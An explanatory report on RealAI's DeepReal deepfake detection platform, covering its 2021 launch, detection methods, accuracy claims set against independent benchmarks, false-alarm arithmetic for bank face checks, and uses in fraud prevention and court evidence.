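# DeepReal: RealAI's deepfake detection system, its uses and its place in Chinese regulation

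## What is DeepReal, and who makes it?

DeepReal is a software platform for detecting deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings in which AI has fabricated or altered a person's face or voice. RealAI (瑞莱智慧), a Beijing company that specialises in AI security, launched it in July 2021. The company grew out of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and sells mainly to businesses and public bodies. RealAI still offers deepfake detection in late 2026, though later reports use other names for this work. Most public information about DeepReal comes from company statements that Chinese newspapers and trade outlets passed on.

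### Deepfakes

A face swap replaces the face in a photo or video with someone else's. Expression manipulation keeps the person's identity but changes their facial movements, for example to make a politician's lips match words the politician never spoke. According to the survey *语音深度伪造及其检测技术研究进展* (2024), fake voices come mainly from speech synthesis, which typically generates speech from text, and voice conversion, which makes a recording of one speaker sound like another.

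In *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, a presentation for an industry alliance on digital identity, Zhang Wu (张武, 2024) starts the history of deepfakes in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes while a second learns to tell them from real images. The first face-swap video appeared on Reddit in 2017. In 2019, ZAO, a Chinese app that put users' faces into film scenes, raised concerns about privacy and data security.

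Live deepfakes came next. For 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter joined a Microsoft Teams call and saw their own face, including stubble and eye bags, on another person's body. Haotian AI, a Chinese program that its sellers market to scammers, made the swap on a gaming laptop. By November 2026, one photo and a written description were enough to make a very realistic video, according to *AI鉴伪，如何“道高一丈”?* in Beijing Daily (北京日报, 2026). Viewers recognise fake images from modern models only about half the time, according to *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, an article from the Montreal research institute Mila.

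### Detectors and their mistakes

A detector is a model that scores how likely a file is to be synthetic. Reality Defender (2024), another vendor, gives its clients a percentage between 1 and 99, never 0 or 100, because it does not know for certain whether the file is synthetic. RealAI's technology seems to work similarly. Xiao Zihao, a co-founder, told Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2023) that the company's platform judges how likely content is to be a deepfake and acts according to that likelihood.

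To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to pick a threshold above which a file counts as fake. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer misses, where the detector passes a fake as genuine, but more false alarms, where it marks a genuine file as fake. For example, a bank that lowers its threshold catches more impostors but also turns away more honest customers.

Human viewers also raise false alarms and miss fakes. For CCTV News's *如何发现隐藏在声音、视频背后的伪造痕迹？* (央视新闻, 2026), examiners at China's Academy of Forensic Science showed a reporter a clip of a three-person video meeting. One participant was real but looked fake at first glance, because his picture was the poorest of the three and the outline of his face sometimes merged with the background. The other two looked fine but were face swaps. The examiners went through the clip frame by frame and saw that these two never fully closed their eyes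 when they blinked.

Zeng Jinhua, one of the examiners, added that it is fairly easy to prove a file is fake and much harder to prove it is real. Even after trying every professional tool on the market, examiners can only say that they found no trace of forgery. A low score from a detector likewise doesn't prove that a file is real.

A detector's usefulness also depends heavily on generalisation, which is how well it works on fakes made by methods that were absent from its training data. *Learning Real Facial Concepts for Independent Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that on new datasets detectors often mark even real faces as fake, mainly because they rely too much on traces of forgery and have learned too little about real faces.

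Some of RealAI's customers need deepfake detection for remote face verification, in which an app confirms a user's identity through the camera. Such a system typically compares the face with a stored photo and checks that a live person is in front of the camera, which is called a liveness check. ZOLOZ, Ant Group's identity platform, describes one such service for account logins and online payments in its *Product Introductions*.

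A good face swap can defeat the comparison, and criminals have found ways past the liveness check too. Wen Jing (温婧, 2026) reported for Beijing Youth Daily, in *新青年创业场｜当AI迅速发展，谁来做那个守门人*, that some criminals play synthetic video to the camera on a high-definition screen. Yang Jinwei, who heads RealAI's authentication department, told Beijing Daily that others modify phones to get around checks that use red, green and blue light. A deepfake detector adds a test of whether the picture itself is synthetic.

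### RealAI and "third-generation AI"

RealAI was founded in July 2018 with the support of the Tsinghua institute, according to *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (Notrice, 2024). A Beijing municipal fund for the AI industry joined that financing round in April 2024. The company's premises are in Tsinghua's science park, where Beijing Daily found a showroom full of adversarial examples, which are objects or images designed to make an AI model err. One was a pair of glasses with a computed pattern that had fooled the face recognition on more than a dozen phones.

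Tian Tian was RealAI's chief executive when DeepReal launched, Ma Aiping (马爱平, 2021) reported in *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出*, an article for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Tian still held the post in July 2026, when Wen profiled the company. RealAI's chief scientist at the launch was Zhang Bo, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also headed the Tsinghua institute.

The phrase "third-generation AI", which RealAI applied to DeepReal, comes from Zhang. *迈向第三代人工智能* (Zhang, Zhu and Su; 张钹, 朱军, 苏航, 2020) divides the history of AI by method. The first generation, which includes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, used human knowledge expressed as symbols and rules. The second, deep learning, finds patterns in large amounts of data.

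Deep learning is powerful but easy to fool, as the researchers show with an example from their own group's work. A network recognised a photo of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After the researchers added noise too faint for a person to notice, the same network classified the photo as a dog with 99.99% confidence. They propose combining knowledge with data to make AI that is safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible, which they call third-generation AI. In a 2020 interview with Zhou Zhimin (周智敏) of the Shanghai outlet Kankanews, Zhang added that deep learning carries over poorly to new tasks, so a system that has learned to recognise animals has to start again for other objects.

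Both weaknesses matter for a deepfake detector, since forgers want to fool it and keep producing new kinds of fake. But it is hard to tell how much of Zhang's programme went into DeepReal. In describing the launch, Ma uses the term more as a slogan than as a description of a method. It means simply AI that is safe, reliable and trustworthy, and Ma doesn't specify what knowledge the detector combines with its data.

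There is firmer evidence that the company does research on detection. Two RealAI employees, Xiao Zihao and Chen Peng, co-wrote *Real Appearance Modeling for More General Deepfake Detection*, a paper on generalisation, with Tian, Yu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The lead author, Jiahe Tian, is not RealAI's chief executive. Co-authorship does not show that the method was used in a product.

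### The 2021 launch

RealAI presented DeepReal at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, held from 8 to 10 July 2021. According to Ma's report, the company announced a platform that tells real images from fake ones across many formats and levels of quality. RealAI claimed an accuracy above 99% on certain datasets and a speed of 30 milliseconds per frame. The per-frame speed suggests that the platform could also process video frame by frame.

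Tang Jiayu, a vice-president, foresaw three uses:

- screening online content for fakes
- reviewing face data, presumably the pictures that people submit to prove who they are
- checking whether photographic and video evidence is authentic

The last of these was also the first example Tian gave of why detection was necessary. Police and courts rely on images, and deepfakes put that evidence in doubt. Tian also warned of much larger dangers, such as states using fakes to smear politicians, damage relations between countries or disrupt military and intelligence operations. Finance and medicine wanted AI for more demanding work, and Tian considered security problems the industry's bottleneck. A company that sells AI security has an obvious interest in making that claim, though the concern about evidence has remained valid.

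Tang made a more practical case, arguing that human moderators could no longer tell real content from fake, that new forgery methods kept appearing, and that files changed as they spread online. Tang added that detection models also had structural flaws. Tang concluded that detection needs constant upgrading and urged regulators to set up specialist teams.

### RealBelieve

For its first six years, RealAI sold to organisations. The company told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based English-language outlet, for *China Has a Problem With AI Fraud* that its early products helped banks, mobile networks and technology firms protect their platforms and face recognition systems. RealAI decided to build something for consumers after OpenAI presented Sora, a video generator, in February 2024. Xiao said that Sora's debut "made me feel that there would be a surge in new threats".

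The result was RealBelieve, which the company released on 21 June 2024, according to *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* (Sun, 2024), a report for the business outlet TMTPost. Xiao said that development took three months and that most of the work went into compressing the company's existing detection models to run in real time on an ordinary computer.

Like antivirus software, RealBelieve scans material while the user browses the web or talks on a video call, and shows an alert when it detects AI-generated content. Earlier tools in China had required users to upload each file to a website. RealAI planned to release RealBelieve as a program and a browser plugin, and claimed that it could flag content that is "over 90% AI-generated" within milliseconds. The 90% figure could refer to the share of the content that AI produced or to the detector's score.

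To support its case for a consumer tool, RealAI told Sixth Tone that AI fraud cases had caused losses of 16.7 million yuan ($2.3 million) in 2023 and already 185.7 million yuan in 2024. Early in 2024, an employee of a Hong Kong company lost more than $25 million of its money after a video meeting with a deepfake of a senior executive. That is roughly 180 million yuan at the same exchange rate, so if RealAI counted this case, it accounts for nearly all of the 2024 figure, and the rise looks less like a trend.

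TMTPost called RealBelieve the world's first product to detect AI-generated content in real time. This is wrong, at least for faces in video. Intel's *Certified Human* makes the same claim for the company's own detector, FakeCatcher, and that page was already online on 23 May 2024, four weeks before RealBelieve. FakeCatcher runs on a server and handles up to 72 video streams at once, so RealAI may have been early in bringing such a tool to consumers' own computers. Sixth Tone attributes a more modest claim to RealAI, that RealBelieve was the first real-time tool released in China.

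RealBelieve probably never went on general release. In June 2024 RealAI had not set a release date, and searches for the product find only reports from that month. In November 2026 Beijing Daily interviewed RealAI staff at length but did not mention RealBelieve. The newspaper described public apps that require users to upload suspect files themselves, and wrote that tools with automatic warnings were mostly still in joint development with phone makers. RealBelieve would have been an obvious exception if it had been widely available.

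### One product or several?

Ma's launch report is the only source here that uses the name DeepReal, and searches turn up no product page from RealAI. Later coverage clearly concerns the same line of business but uses several other names for it.

| Date | Source | Name in use | Material it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Ma | DeepReal | Images |
| June 2023 | Xinmin Weekly | "Our platform" | Images and video |
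| April 2024 | Notrice | AI-generated Content Detection Base | AI-generated content in general |
| June 2024 | Sixth Tone | RealBelieve | Text, images, video |
| June 2024 | TMTPost | RealBelieve | Text, images, video, audio |
| November 2026 | Beijing Daily | "Deepfake detection model" | Audio and video, among RealAI's services |

These products likely share technology. RealAI made RealBelieve by shrinking detection models it already had, and DeepReal was its detection platform three years earlier. But none of these sources states the connection, so facts about RealBelieve or the 2026 model may not apply to DeepReal.

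It is unknown whether any product called DeepReal ever checked audio. The launch report counts voice imitation among deepfakes but describes a product that checks images. In 2023 Xiao told Xinmin Weekly that fake voices were becoming more natural, but the detection clues he described, such as editing marks and a face that goes too long without blinking, were all visual. The earliest clear mention of audio detection, by TMTPost in June 2024, concerns RealBelieve, so RealAI offered audio checks by then.

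## How does it detect fakes, and how accurate is it?

Ma's report on the launch of DeepReal gives figures for accuracy and speed but does not describe the method, and searches found no technical description from RealAI. Company staff explained their approach to detection in June 2023 and again in November 2026, without naming DeepReal either time. The 2023 account is probably the better guide to how the original product worked because it is closer to the launch.

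### The methods of 2023

Xiao told Xinmin Weekly that RealAI mainly uses AI to beat AI. He mentioned four methods and said the platform combines the clues it finds.

One method is to train a detector on files labelled genuine or fake, adjusting it until its scores match the labels. The detector can pick up patterns that no person would notice, such as a faint texture one generator leaves in every picture. Yermakov (2026) writes that techniques based on such hidden traces have become increasingly accurate, while newer deepfakes leave fewer clues that people can see. But a new generator may leave different traces. In *破解AI换脸把戏，他们用AI“见招拆招”* (北京日报, 2026), an essay that first appeared in People's Daily on 2 November 2026, Tian Tian compares traditional detectors to police who hunt criminals with a fixed album of known offenders. These detectors do reasonably well on familiar methods of forgery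 and much worse on new ones.

RealAI also looked for inconsistencies between frames. A program that swaps the face in each frame separately may draw it slightly differently each time, making the skin flicker or the outline jump. In the face-swapped meeting that examiners showed CCTV News, part of a tooth and a little hair disappeared. A generator that produces many frames together can keep the face steadier, leaving fewer inconsistencies to detect. The method needs video, and Ma describes DeepReal as a tool for images, so the 2021 version may not have used it.

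A single image can show traces of editing. Xiao explained that a face swap usually alters an existing face, which leaves marks unlike those of a real camera. For example, there may be a seam where the new face meets the old head, or the two may differ in graininess. A picture generated from scratch has no such seam. Zeng, the forensic examiner, said that sending a video over a network lowers its quality and can erase many signs of forgery, as can deliberate processing by forgers.

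Finally, RealAI checked for implausible behaviour, such as a face that goes too long without blinking. This clue is less reliable now. The swapped faces in Zeng's clip did blink, though their eyes never closed completely. Other clues of this type still work against many live swaps. In a demonstration for Beijing Daily, Mao Shan of Hongshan Ruida, a company that trains staff in security, held a hand upright in front of a swapped face. The hand turned half transparent, and the glasses and mouth seemed to float on top of it. Mao said that some models may handle this better, but at a much higher cost.

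Xiao already conceded in 2023 that face swaps were becoming smoother and more realistic, and that traditional methods were struggling to keep up.

### Audio

RealAI has not disclosed how it detects fake voices. TMTPost reported that RealBelieve users could upload audio files for checking, but gave no method or accuracy figure. Beijing Daily reported in 2026 that the company assesses suspicious recordings, but also gave no details.

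Forensic examiners do explain their methods, but these mostly concern a different type of forgery. Geng Puyang, an examiner at the Academy of Forensic Science, played CCTV News a recording that sounded continuous but came from two devices. Every device adds its own background noise, even in a silent room. A spectrogram, which plots a sound's energy at each frequency, showed that the noise at 6,000 to 7,000 hertz changed partway through.

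Forgers also paste in two or three words to change what a speaker meant. Geng can spot this when the same words occur elsewhere in the recording. Nobody says a phrase in exactly the same way twice, so two identical spectrograms mean that someone copied the sound. Both clues reveal that real speech was cut and pasted. A cloned voice generated in one piece may not contain either, so a detector for cloned voices has to rely on other clues.

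### The Bayesian approach of 2026

By November 2026, RealAI was trying harder to prepare for unfamiliar fakes. Yang told Beijing Daily that a special team follows new models, methods and tools week by week. The team tests the leading generators and tries to reproduce how they make their content. This should make the detector familiar with new public generators sooner. It helps less against private tools, and Yang said criminal groups abroad package and sell their own attack tools.

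RealAI also used a Bayesian neural network. Tian writes that the team's early methods were not very accurate and always lagged behind the forgers. Tian, who had studied Bayesian deep learning as a student, realized that a detector could return "uncertain" when it didn't have enough evidence to call a file real or fake.

An ordinary network has fixed weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a file into a score. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for each weight. To check a file, the software draws a set of weights from these distributions, computes a score, and repeats this several times with fresh draws. The final probability is the average:

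p(y|x) ≈ (1/T) Σ p(y|x, wₜ)

Here x is the file, y is the verdict "fake", wₜ is the set of weights in run t, and T is the number of runs. This is the standard formula. RealAI has not published its own version, how many runs it uses, or how much disagreement it treats as uncertain.

Repeated runs can show when a verdict is unreliable. Suppose five runs on one video give fake-probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.97. The mean is 0.97 and the runs agree, so the software can mark the video as fake. A second video gets 0.95, 0.10, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.85. The mean is 0.58, which is above a threshold of 0.5, but the runs disagree so much that the verdict is unreliable and a person should check the video. An ordinary network runs only once, with fixed weights. It would report the second video as a near-certain fake if it had the weights that gave 0.95, or pass it as genuine if it had those that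 gave 0.10.

The spread of the scores also matters. Five scores of 0.58 would have the same average as the second video's scores, but every version of the network would then give the file an ambiguous score. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data was not enough to determine how to judge such a file. According to Tian, it can mean that the file came from an unknown generator, was heavily reworked, or mixes human and machine work. RealAI then concentrates further training on these difficult files.

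Agreement between runs shows that the network is confident, but it can still be wrong. All the runs use weights learned from the same training data, so they can share a blind spot. If a new generator leaves none of the traces found in that data, five runs might return 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, and the fake would pass as genuine without any warning. Beijing Daily blurs this point by writing that agreement means strong evidence that a file is real, though the runs can also agree that a file is fake. Tian says more carefully that agreement means the evidence is sufficient.

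Beijing Daily adds that RealAI combines the network's output with checks on whether the body looks and behaves realistically. It doesn't say which features RealAI checks, but blinking would be an obvious candidate.

### RealAI's accuracy claims

In 2021 RealAI claimed that DeepReal was over 99% accurate, which Ma says applied to academic datasets and to online fakes made with ZAO and other popular tools. In 2023 Xiao claimed that the company's usual methods reached 99.9% on public datasets and that their accuracy in commercial use was among the best in the industry, but gave no number for commercial use. According to Tian's essay, the improved model recognises over 80% of synthetic data from new generation methods, which is a harder task.

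These figures measure different things, so they don't show that RealAI's detectors got worse. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, on both genuine and fake files, that are correct. Tian's figure is the share of fakes that the model catches, so it may miss up to one new fake in five. Tian gives no false-alarm rate, writing only that the misjudgement rate is under effective control. Without that rate, the 80% is hard to interpret, since a detector could reach it by marking 80% of all files as fake at random. The figure also may not refer to faces, because the essay discusses fake text too, and "heavily reworked" describes text at least as well as video.

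RealAI also has not said what mix of genuine and fake files its accuracy figures are based on, which datasets it chose, or whether the detector had trained on other files from the same datasets, which would make the test much easier. The mix matters because if 99 of every 100 test files are genuine, a detector that labels every file genuine is 99% accurate but catches no fakes. Ma introduces the 2021 results with "data show" and doesn't say who measured them. Searches found no official or independent evaluation of DeepReal.

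The claimed speed of 30 milliseconds per frame is about 33 frames a second, enough to keep up with ordinary video at 25. RealAI did not specify the hardware, which matters because a data-centre chip is far faster than a laptop. The figure may also not apply to the Bayesian model. Five runs in a row at the old speed of 30 milliseconds would take 150 milliseconds, or about seven frames a second, though RealAI could avoid the delay by running them in parallel or checking only some frames.

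### How other detectors do on new fakes

RealAI's figures for public datasets are believable, because academic detectors score just as well on them. In *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025), Shi, Li and colleagues trained a detector called F3Net on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated YouTube videos, and it reached 99.95% accuracy on that dataset. They then tested it and five other detectors on fakes more like those in circulation.

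The researchers built the RedFace dataset from 7,411 clear photos of 1,023 celebrities. Most earlier datasets contain fakes made with methods from academic papers, whereas RedFace contains over 60,000 images and 1,000 videos from nine commercial platforms, several of which keep their methods secret. The team chose platforms whose output people found hard to recognise as fake. The dataset covers wholly synthetic faces, face swaps, edited features such as added glasses, and reenactment, which transfers one person's expressions to another's face.

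The table gives each detector's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher fake-score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. An AUC far below 50% means the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real files.

| Detector | Dataset it trained on | RedFace: synthetic faces | RedFace: face swaps | RedFace: edited features | RedFace: reenactment |
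|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.9% | 50% | 36% | 59% | 71% |
| CViT | 91% | 54% | 61% | 50% | 67% |
| F3Net | 99.8% | 44% | 54% | 50% | 58% |
| GramNet | 77% | 83% | 53% | 65% | 52% |
| DIRE | 100% | 83% | 57% | 66% | 93% |
| UFD | 99.2% | 11% | 81% | 71% | 46% |

Scores near 100% on familiar data were a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data. Xception, F3Net and UFD fell to around 50% on average. UFD scored 11% on synthetic faces because it consistently rated the fakes as more genuine than the photos, a real example of the shared blind spot. DIRE did best overall. It was designed for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and Shi and colleagues suspect that many of the platforms use such models.

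Training on the right type of fake helped, but compression could undo the gain. After training on RedFace's own images with edited features, DIRE had an AUC of 94% on mildly compressed test images and 24% on heavily compressed ones. This fits Zeng's warning about files that have been sent over a network.

These results show why 99.9% on public datasets is weak evidence of how well a detector handles new fakes. DeepReal may not fail in the same way, because the researchers tested academic detectors, some of them several years old, and a company that studies new generators every week can add their output to its training data.

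Fakes in Chinese-language video are also hard to detect. In *面向人脸视频防伪检测的大规模中文数据测评基准*, Bei Yijun (贝毅君), Lou Hengrui (娄恒瑞) and colleagues assembled 434,727 samples for a Chinese-language benchmark and tested 16 detection models. Accuracy stayed below 85% for models that used only the picture and below 70% for those that used both picture and sound. When the researchers tested the models on other data, accuracy varied by 19.6% on average.

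### A method based on facial movement

*ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need examples of fakes. It tests whether the face in a video moves as that person's face normally does when they speak. The researchers, from the University of Tokyo and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, first trained a model on 445 hours of ordinary video to predict facial movements from speech. They then add a small set of extra weights for one individual and train these on genuine videos of that person.

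To check a suspect video, the software converts the face in each frame into 53 numbers that describe the expression and the position of the jaw. It adds random noise to this sequence, and the model tries to predict the noise from the noisy movements and the speech. It does so once with the individual's extra weights and once without them:

score = error with the individual's weights / error without them

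If the video is genuine, the extra weights should reduce the error and give a low score. If someone else's movements drive the face, the weights help less. The division matters because some speech is harder to predict, whoever is talking.

For their hardest test, the researchers used Sora 2, a later version of OpenAI's video generator. They collected 36 genuine eight-second clips of three well-known people and made 36 fakes with similar scenes and words. Their method had an average AUC of 94%. The 23 earlier detectors ranged from 8% to 81% and averaged 49%, about the same as random guessing.

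Two of those detectors use clues like the ones Xiao described in 2023. Face X-ray, which looks for the seam around a pasted face, had an AUC of 23%, and AltFreezing, which looks for inconsistencies between frames, had 27%. AltFreezing had averaged 90% on four older datasets, so its method worked until the fakes changed. DIRE, the best detector on RedFace, scored 37%. ID-Reveal, the strongest of the 23, also compares the suspect video with genuine footage of the same person.

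The method's AUC of 94% measures how well it ranks fakes against genuine clips, while the share of fakes it catches depends on the threshold. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics therefore misreads the result in its press release, *Researchers develop new method for detecting manipulated videos*, when it writes that the method correctly identified almost 95% of the manipulated videos. On a Korean dataset where Shiohara and colleagues did set thresholds, an AUC of 95% corresponded to an accuracy of between 86% and 91%. The Sora 2 test also covered only three people, with AUCs of 100%, 99% and 85%, so adding a few more people could change the average considerably.

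Still, the approach has an advantage over methods that search for traces of forgery. Under severe video compression, AltFreezing's AUC fell by 37 percentage points, while the new method's fell by only 2. A generator would probably have to copy a person's manner of speaking as well as their looks to defeat it.

RealAI could not use this method for all its work. The method needs about a minute of genuine video of the person, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, but a remote identity check often has only a stored photo. It is also slow, taking about 46 seconds to process an eight-second clip on a powerful data-centre chip. At the speed RealAI claimed in 2021, DeepReal would process the same clip in six seconds if the clip ran at 25 frames a second. We don't know which of the two would catch more Sora 2 fakes, because neither this study nor RedFace tested any RealAI product.

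## Who uses it, and for what?

None of the reports on RealAI names a customer that uses DeepReal. According to Ma, Tang described the platform's uses as plans at its launch in 2021. Later reports mention types of existing customers, such as banks and regulators, but as customers of RealAI's detection technology in general or of the company as a whole.

### The customers RealAI describes

Tian told TMTPost in June 2024 that RealAI had served over 100 clients in government, finance and other sectors. In a May 2025 recruitment notice, RealAI (2025) put the number at several hundred, including national ministries and state-owned enterprises. Both counts cover the whole company, which also sells large AI models for particular industries, so some of these clients may never have bought deepfake detection.

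The table lists what RealAI says it does for each type of customer.

| Customer | Service | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Some financial institutions | Blocking deepfakes during real-name checks | Xinmin Weekly, June 2023 |
| Major banks, mobile networks, technology firms | Protecting platforms and face recognition from deepfakes | Sixth Tone, June 2024 |
| National ministries, state-owned enterprises | Not specified | RealAI, May 2025 |
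| Financial and government bodies | Detecting fakes during face verification | Beijing Daily, November 2026 |
| Internet regulators | Identifying AI-generated content and helping to assess suspicious clips about trending events | Beijing Daily, November 2026 |
| Police | Developing AI agents for casework | Beijing Daily, November 2026 |

Face verification is the most consistently reported use, with three reports over more than three years. But all three rely on information from the company, so they don't confirm one another.

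Beijing Daily lists AI agents for police casework alongside RealAI's detection services but doesn't explain what they do. An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. These agents may have nothing to do with deepfakes and could just as well search records or summarise files, so they are not evidence that police use DeepReal.

A limited search of procurement notices and customers' own statements found no contract that names RealAI's detector, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Customers also have a good reason not to disclose what they use, because criminals could use a public customer list to choose targets. Yang told Beijing Daily that once a criminal group has broken one identity verification system, it can attack every institution that bought the same system.

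Use by media organisations is unconfirmed too. Xiao told Xinmin Weekly in 2023 that RealAI's methods could spot livestreams in which AI copies of celebrities sell goods, but he didn't say who had ordered such monitoring. A brief search found no newsroom or broadcaster that says it uses the company's technology.

Investors put several hundred million yuan into RealAI over two rounds, according to 投中网's *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (July 2026). One of them was a digital trade fund that belongs to China Merchants Group. The report does not show that any investor is also a customer.

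### Face verification at a bank

Suppose a customer wants to open an account from home. A typical check runs as follows:

1. The app asks the customer to face the camera and make a few movements, such as opening their mouth or shaking their head.
2. Software compares the face with a stored photo of the person the customer claims to be.
3. The bank's systems test whether a live person is in front of the camera and whether the picture is authentic.
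4. The bank accepts the customer, refuses, or asks for more proof.

The third step involves more than the movements on the screen. An employee of a large bank told China National Radio for *能点头会眨眼却不是真人，谁在帮AI深度伪造“假人脸”通过验证？* (2026) that, in the background, the system may examine image noise, texture, the depth of the scene and whether light and shadow are consistent. Each check can expose a different problem. For example, a face on a flat screen has no real depth, and the light on a swapped face may not match the light in the room.

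A deepfake detector belongs in this third step, next to the liveness check, and scores the same pictures. RealAI has not published details of how its detector connects to a bank's system.

It is also unclear what RealAI's customers do after an alert. Xiao did not say how the platform responds to different scores. A bank could, for example, let customers with low scores continue, ask those with medium scores for a second form of proof, and block transactions with high scores until staff have spoken to the customer. Files that the Bayesian network marks as "uncertain" would fit in the medium group.

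### The Hangzhou case

In 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published a case in which two defendants, Zhang and Wang, used face-swapping software to get past face verification. According to China National Radio, they obtained strangers' photos, phone numbers and identity details, made fake verification videos and logged in to the victims' accounts on a shopping platform. They sold the delivery addresses and shopping cart contents they found there. They also took money to get people through real-name checks under false identities.

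The court ruled at first instance that the two had violated many people's rights over their personal information and harmed the public interest. Ye Yongqing, a judge's assistant at the court, said this was worse than an ordinary data leak, which exposes information, because someone who defeats identity verification can take over a victim's account, move their money and act in their name.

The case shows that two people can carry out this kind of attack. It doesn't show that a bank's checks would have failed, since it concerned a shopping platform and the broadcaster doesn't say how strict that platform's checks were. It is also not known whether a deepfake detector would have caught the videos. China National Radio adds that such attacks used to require a professional team but now take only open-source tools and a phone.

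Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, advised users to turn on a second form of proof, such as a code sent to their phone. This helps against someone who has only a photo, but it helps less in many of the fraud cases Yang described to Beijing Daily. In those cases, victims had tapped an unfamiliar link and installed malware that stole their codes, and the criminals already had their identity documents, phone numbers and bank card numbers. The detector may then be one of the last safeguards against theft.

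### Why most alerts are false

Nearly everyone who takes a bank's face check is genuine, so even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. If a bank runs one million checks, 100 of which involve fakes, and the detector is equally accurate on fakes and genuine faces, most of its alarms will be false unless it is right at least 99.99% of the time.

| | Right 99% of the time | Right 99.9% of the time |
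|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 99 | about 100 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real fakes | 1% | 9% |

The false alarms come from the 999,900 genuine customers, and 1% of them is 9,999 people. In general, the share of alerts that are real fakes is

share = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the proportion of checks that involve fakes, c is the proportion of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the proportion of genuine faces that it wrongly marks as fake. When p is tiny, f matters far more than c. For the bank to get only one false alarm per fake caught, f would have to be about 0.01%.

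A bank may therefore prefer a detector that misses more fakes. If a higher threshold reduced c to 80% and f to 0.01%, the bank would catch 80 fakes and get 100 false alarms. Compared with the 99% detector, it would miss 19 more fakes but spare almost 9,900 honest customers an alert.

How useful this is depends on what happens after an alert. If an employee spends three minutes on each one, 9,999 false alarms take about 500 hours. If the app only asks for another form of proof, most customers lose a few seconds, and the bank can set a lower threshold.

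### OneConnect's numbers

OneConnect, a rival that belongs to the Ping An financial group, does publish some figures from actual use. In October 2026 it claimed in a promotional text, *金融壹账通携手平安数字银行完成香港金管局GenA.I.沙盒测试* (日照新闻网, 2026), that financial institutions in mainland China had used its detection technology over 90 million times. It also claimed to have blocked more than 20,000 attacks and reported a detection rate above 99%.

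This comes to about one blocked attack per 4,500 calls, or 222 per million. The assumption above of 100 fakes per million is therefore plausible, although OneConnect doesn't say how many of the attacks were deepfakes. At 222 fakes per million, a detector that was right 99% of the time would raise about 45 false alarms for every fake it caught.

Like RealAI, OneConnect gives no false-alarm rate. If the 20,000 includes every customer the system blocked, it turned away very few honest people, but there could have been many more false alarms if the figure includes only attacks confirmed later.

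OneConnect also names customers. In October 2025, PAObank (2025), Ping An's digital bank in Hong Kong, announced with OneConnect that they would test deepfake detection in a programme run by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. They completed the test a year later, using the technology to check customers' selfies in real time. But the bank and OneConnect belong to the same group, so this is weaker evidence than a purchase by an unrelated bank. In its promotional text, OneConnect reports that the test was a success but gives no results. It also mentions an agreement from May 2026 to help build a deepfake detection system for the Hong Kong police, an outside customer.

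RealAI gave no comparable counts of checks or blocked attacks in its interviews with Xinmin Weekly, Sixth Tone, TMTPost and Beijing Daily. The lack of figures doesn't mean that its detector is used less or works less well.

### Suspicious clips and the anti-fraud app

False alarms are less of a problem when someone has already picked out suspicious files, as in RealAI's work for internet regulators. Suppose a regulator submits 1,000 clips and half are fake. A detector that is right 99% of the time catches 495 fakes and raises five false alarms, so 99% of its alerts are correct, compared with 1% for the same detector at the bank.

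The detector may be right less than 99% of the time on such clips. Several platforms may have compressed a clip about a trending event, and the tests on RedFace showed how badly compression can affect a detector. The clip may also come from a new generator. Beijing Daily says RealAI helps with the assessment, which suggests that the regulator makes the final decision.

Members of the public can also upload a suspicious video, voice recording or picture to the National Anti-Fraud Center app, which checks it for traces of AI generation. Jiang Guoli, head of the criminal investigation bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security, described the service in July 2026 but did not name the technology's supplier (*公安部：国家反诈App可一键识破AI伪装，鉴别伪造信息*, 21世纪经济报道, 2026). Beijing Daily discusses the app and RealAI in the same article but doesn't connect them, so there is no basis for crediting RealAI with the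 service.

The app only checks uploaded files, so it can't warn someone during a live video call, and by the time the victim has a recording to upload, the money may be gone. The user also has to be suspicious enough to run the check. If the app misses a fake, someone who had doubts about the video may then trust it. Zhu Daixiang, the founder of Hongshan Ruida, told Beijing Daily that anyone whose friend or relative asks for money on a video call should hang up, then phone them or meet them in person.

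### Evidence in court

Checking evidence was one of the uses RealAI planned for DeepReal in 2021, but no report shows a court or forensic institute using it. This is harder than checking faces for a bank, which controls how its app records the customer and can ask for another attempt if the picture is poor. A court usually has to work with whatever file it gets, and Zeng warned on CCTV News in July 2026 that many traces of forgery may be gone by then.

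Courts also need to know when a file is genuine, but a detector is worse at showing this than at showing forgery. Suppose experts test 100 genuine and 100 fake videos. The detector catches 80% of the fakes, in line with RealAI's claim for new generation methods. It also wrongly marks 1% of the genuine videos as fake, which is an assumed rate because RealAI hasn't published one. Of the 81 videos it marks as fake, 80 are fake, so an alert would be strong evidence of forgery. But 20 of the 119 videos it passes are also fake, or about one in six, so a pass would leave considerable doubt. This fits Zeng's experience that proving a file is fake is easier than proving it is real.

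A score also gives a judge little to examine. The academy's examiners can point to the frame in which part of a tooth disappears. For audio, they write down every sentence and pause, and listen for changes in the speaker's pronunciation, tone and favourite phrases. The other side's expert can check and dispute each observation. If a detector returns only a score, such as 0.97, an examiner still has to find what is wrong with the video. The detector could save time on a long recording by showing which frames to look at first.

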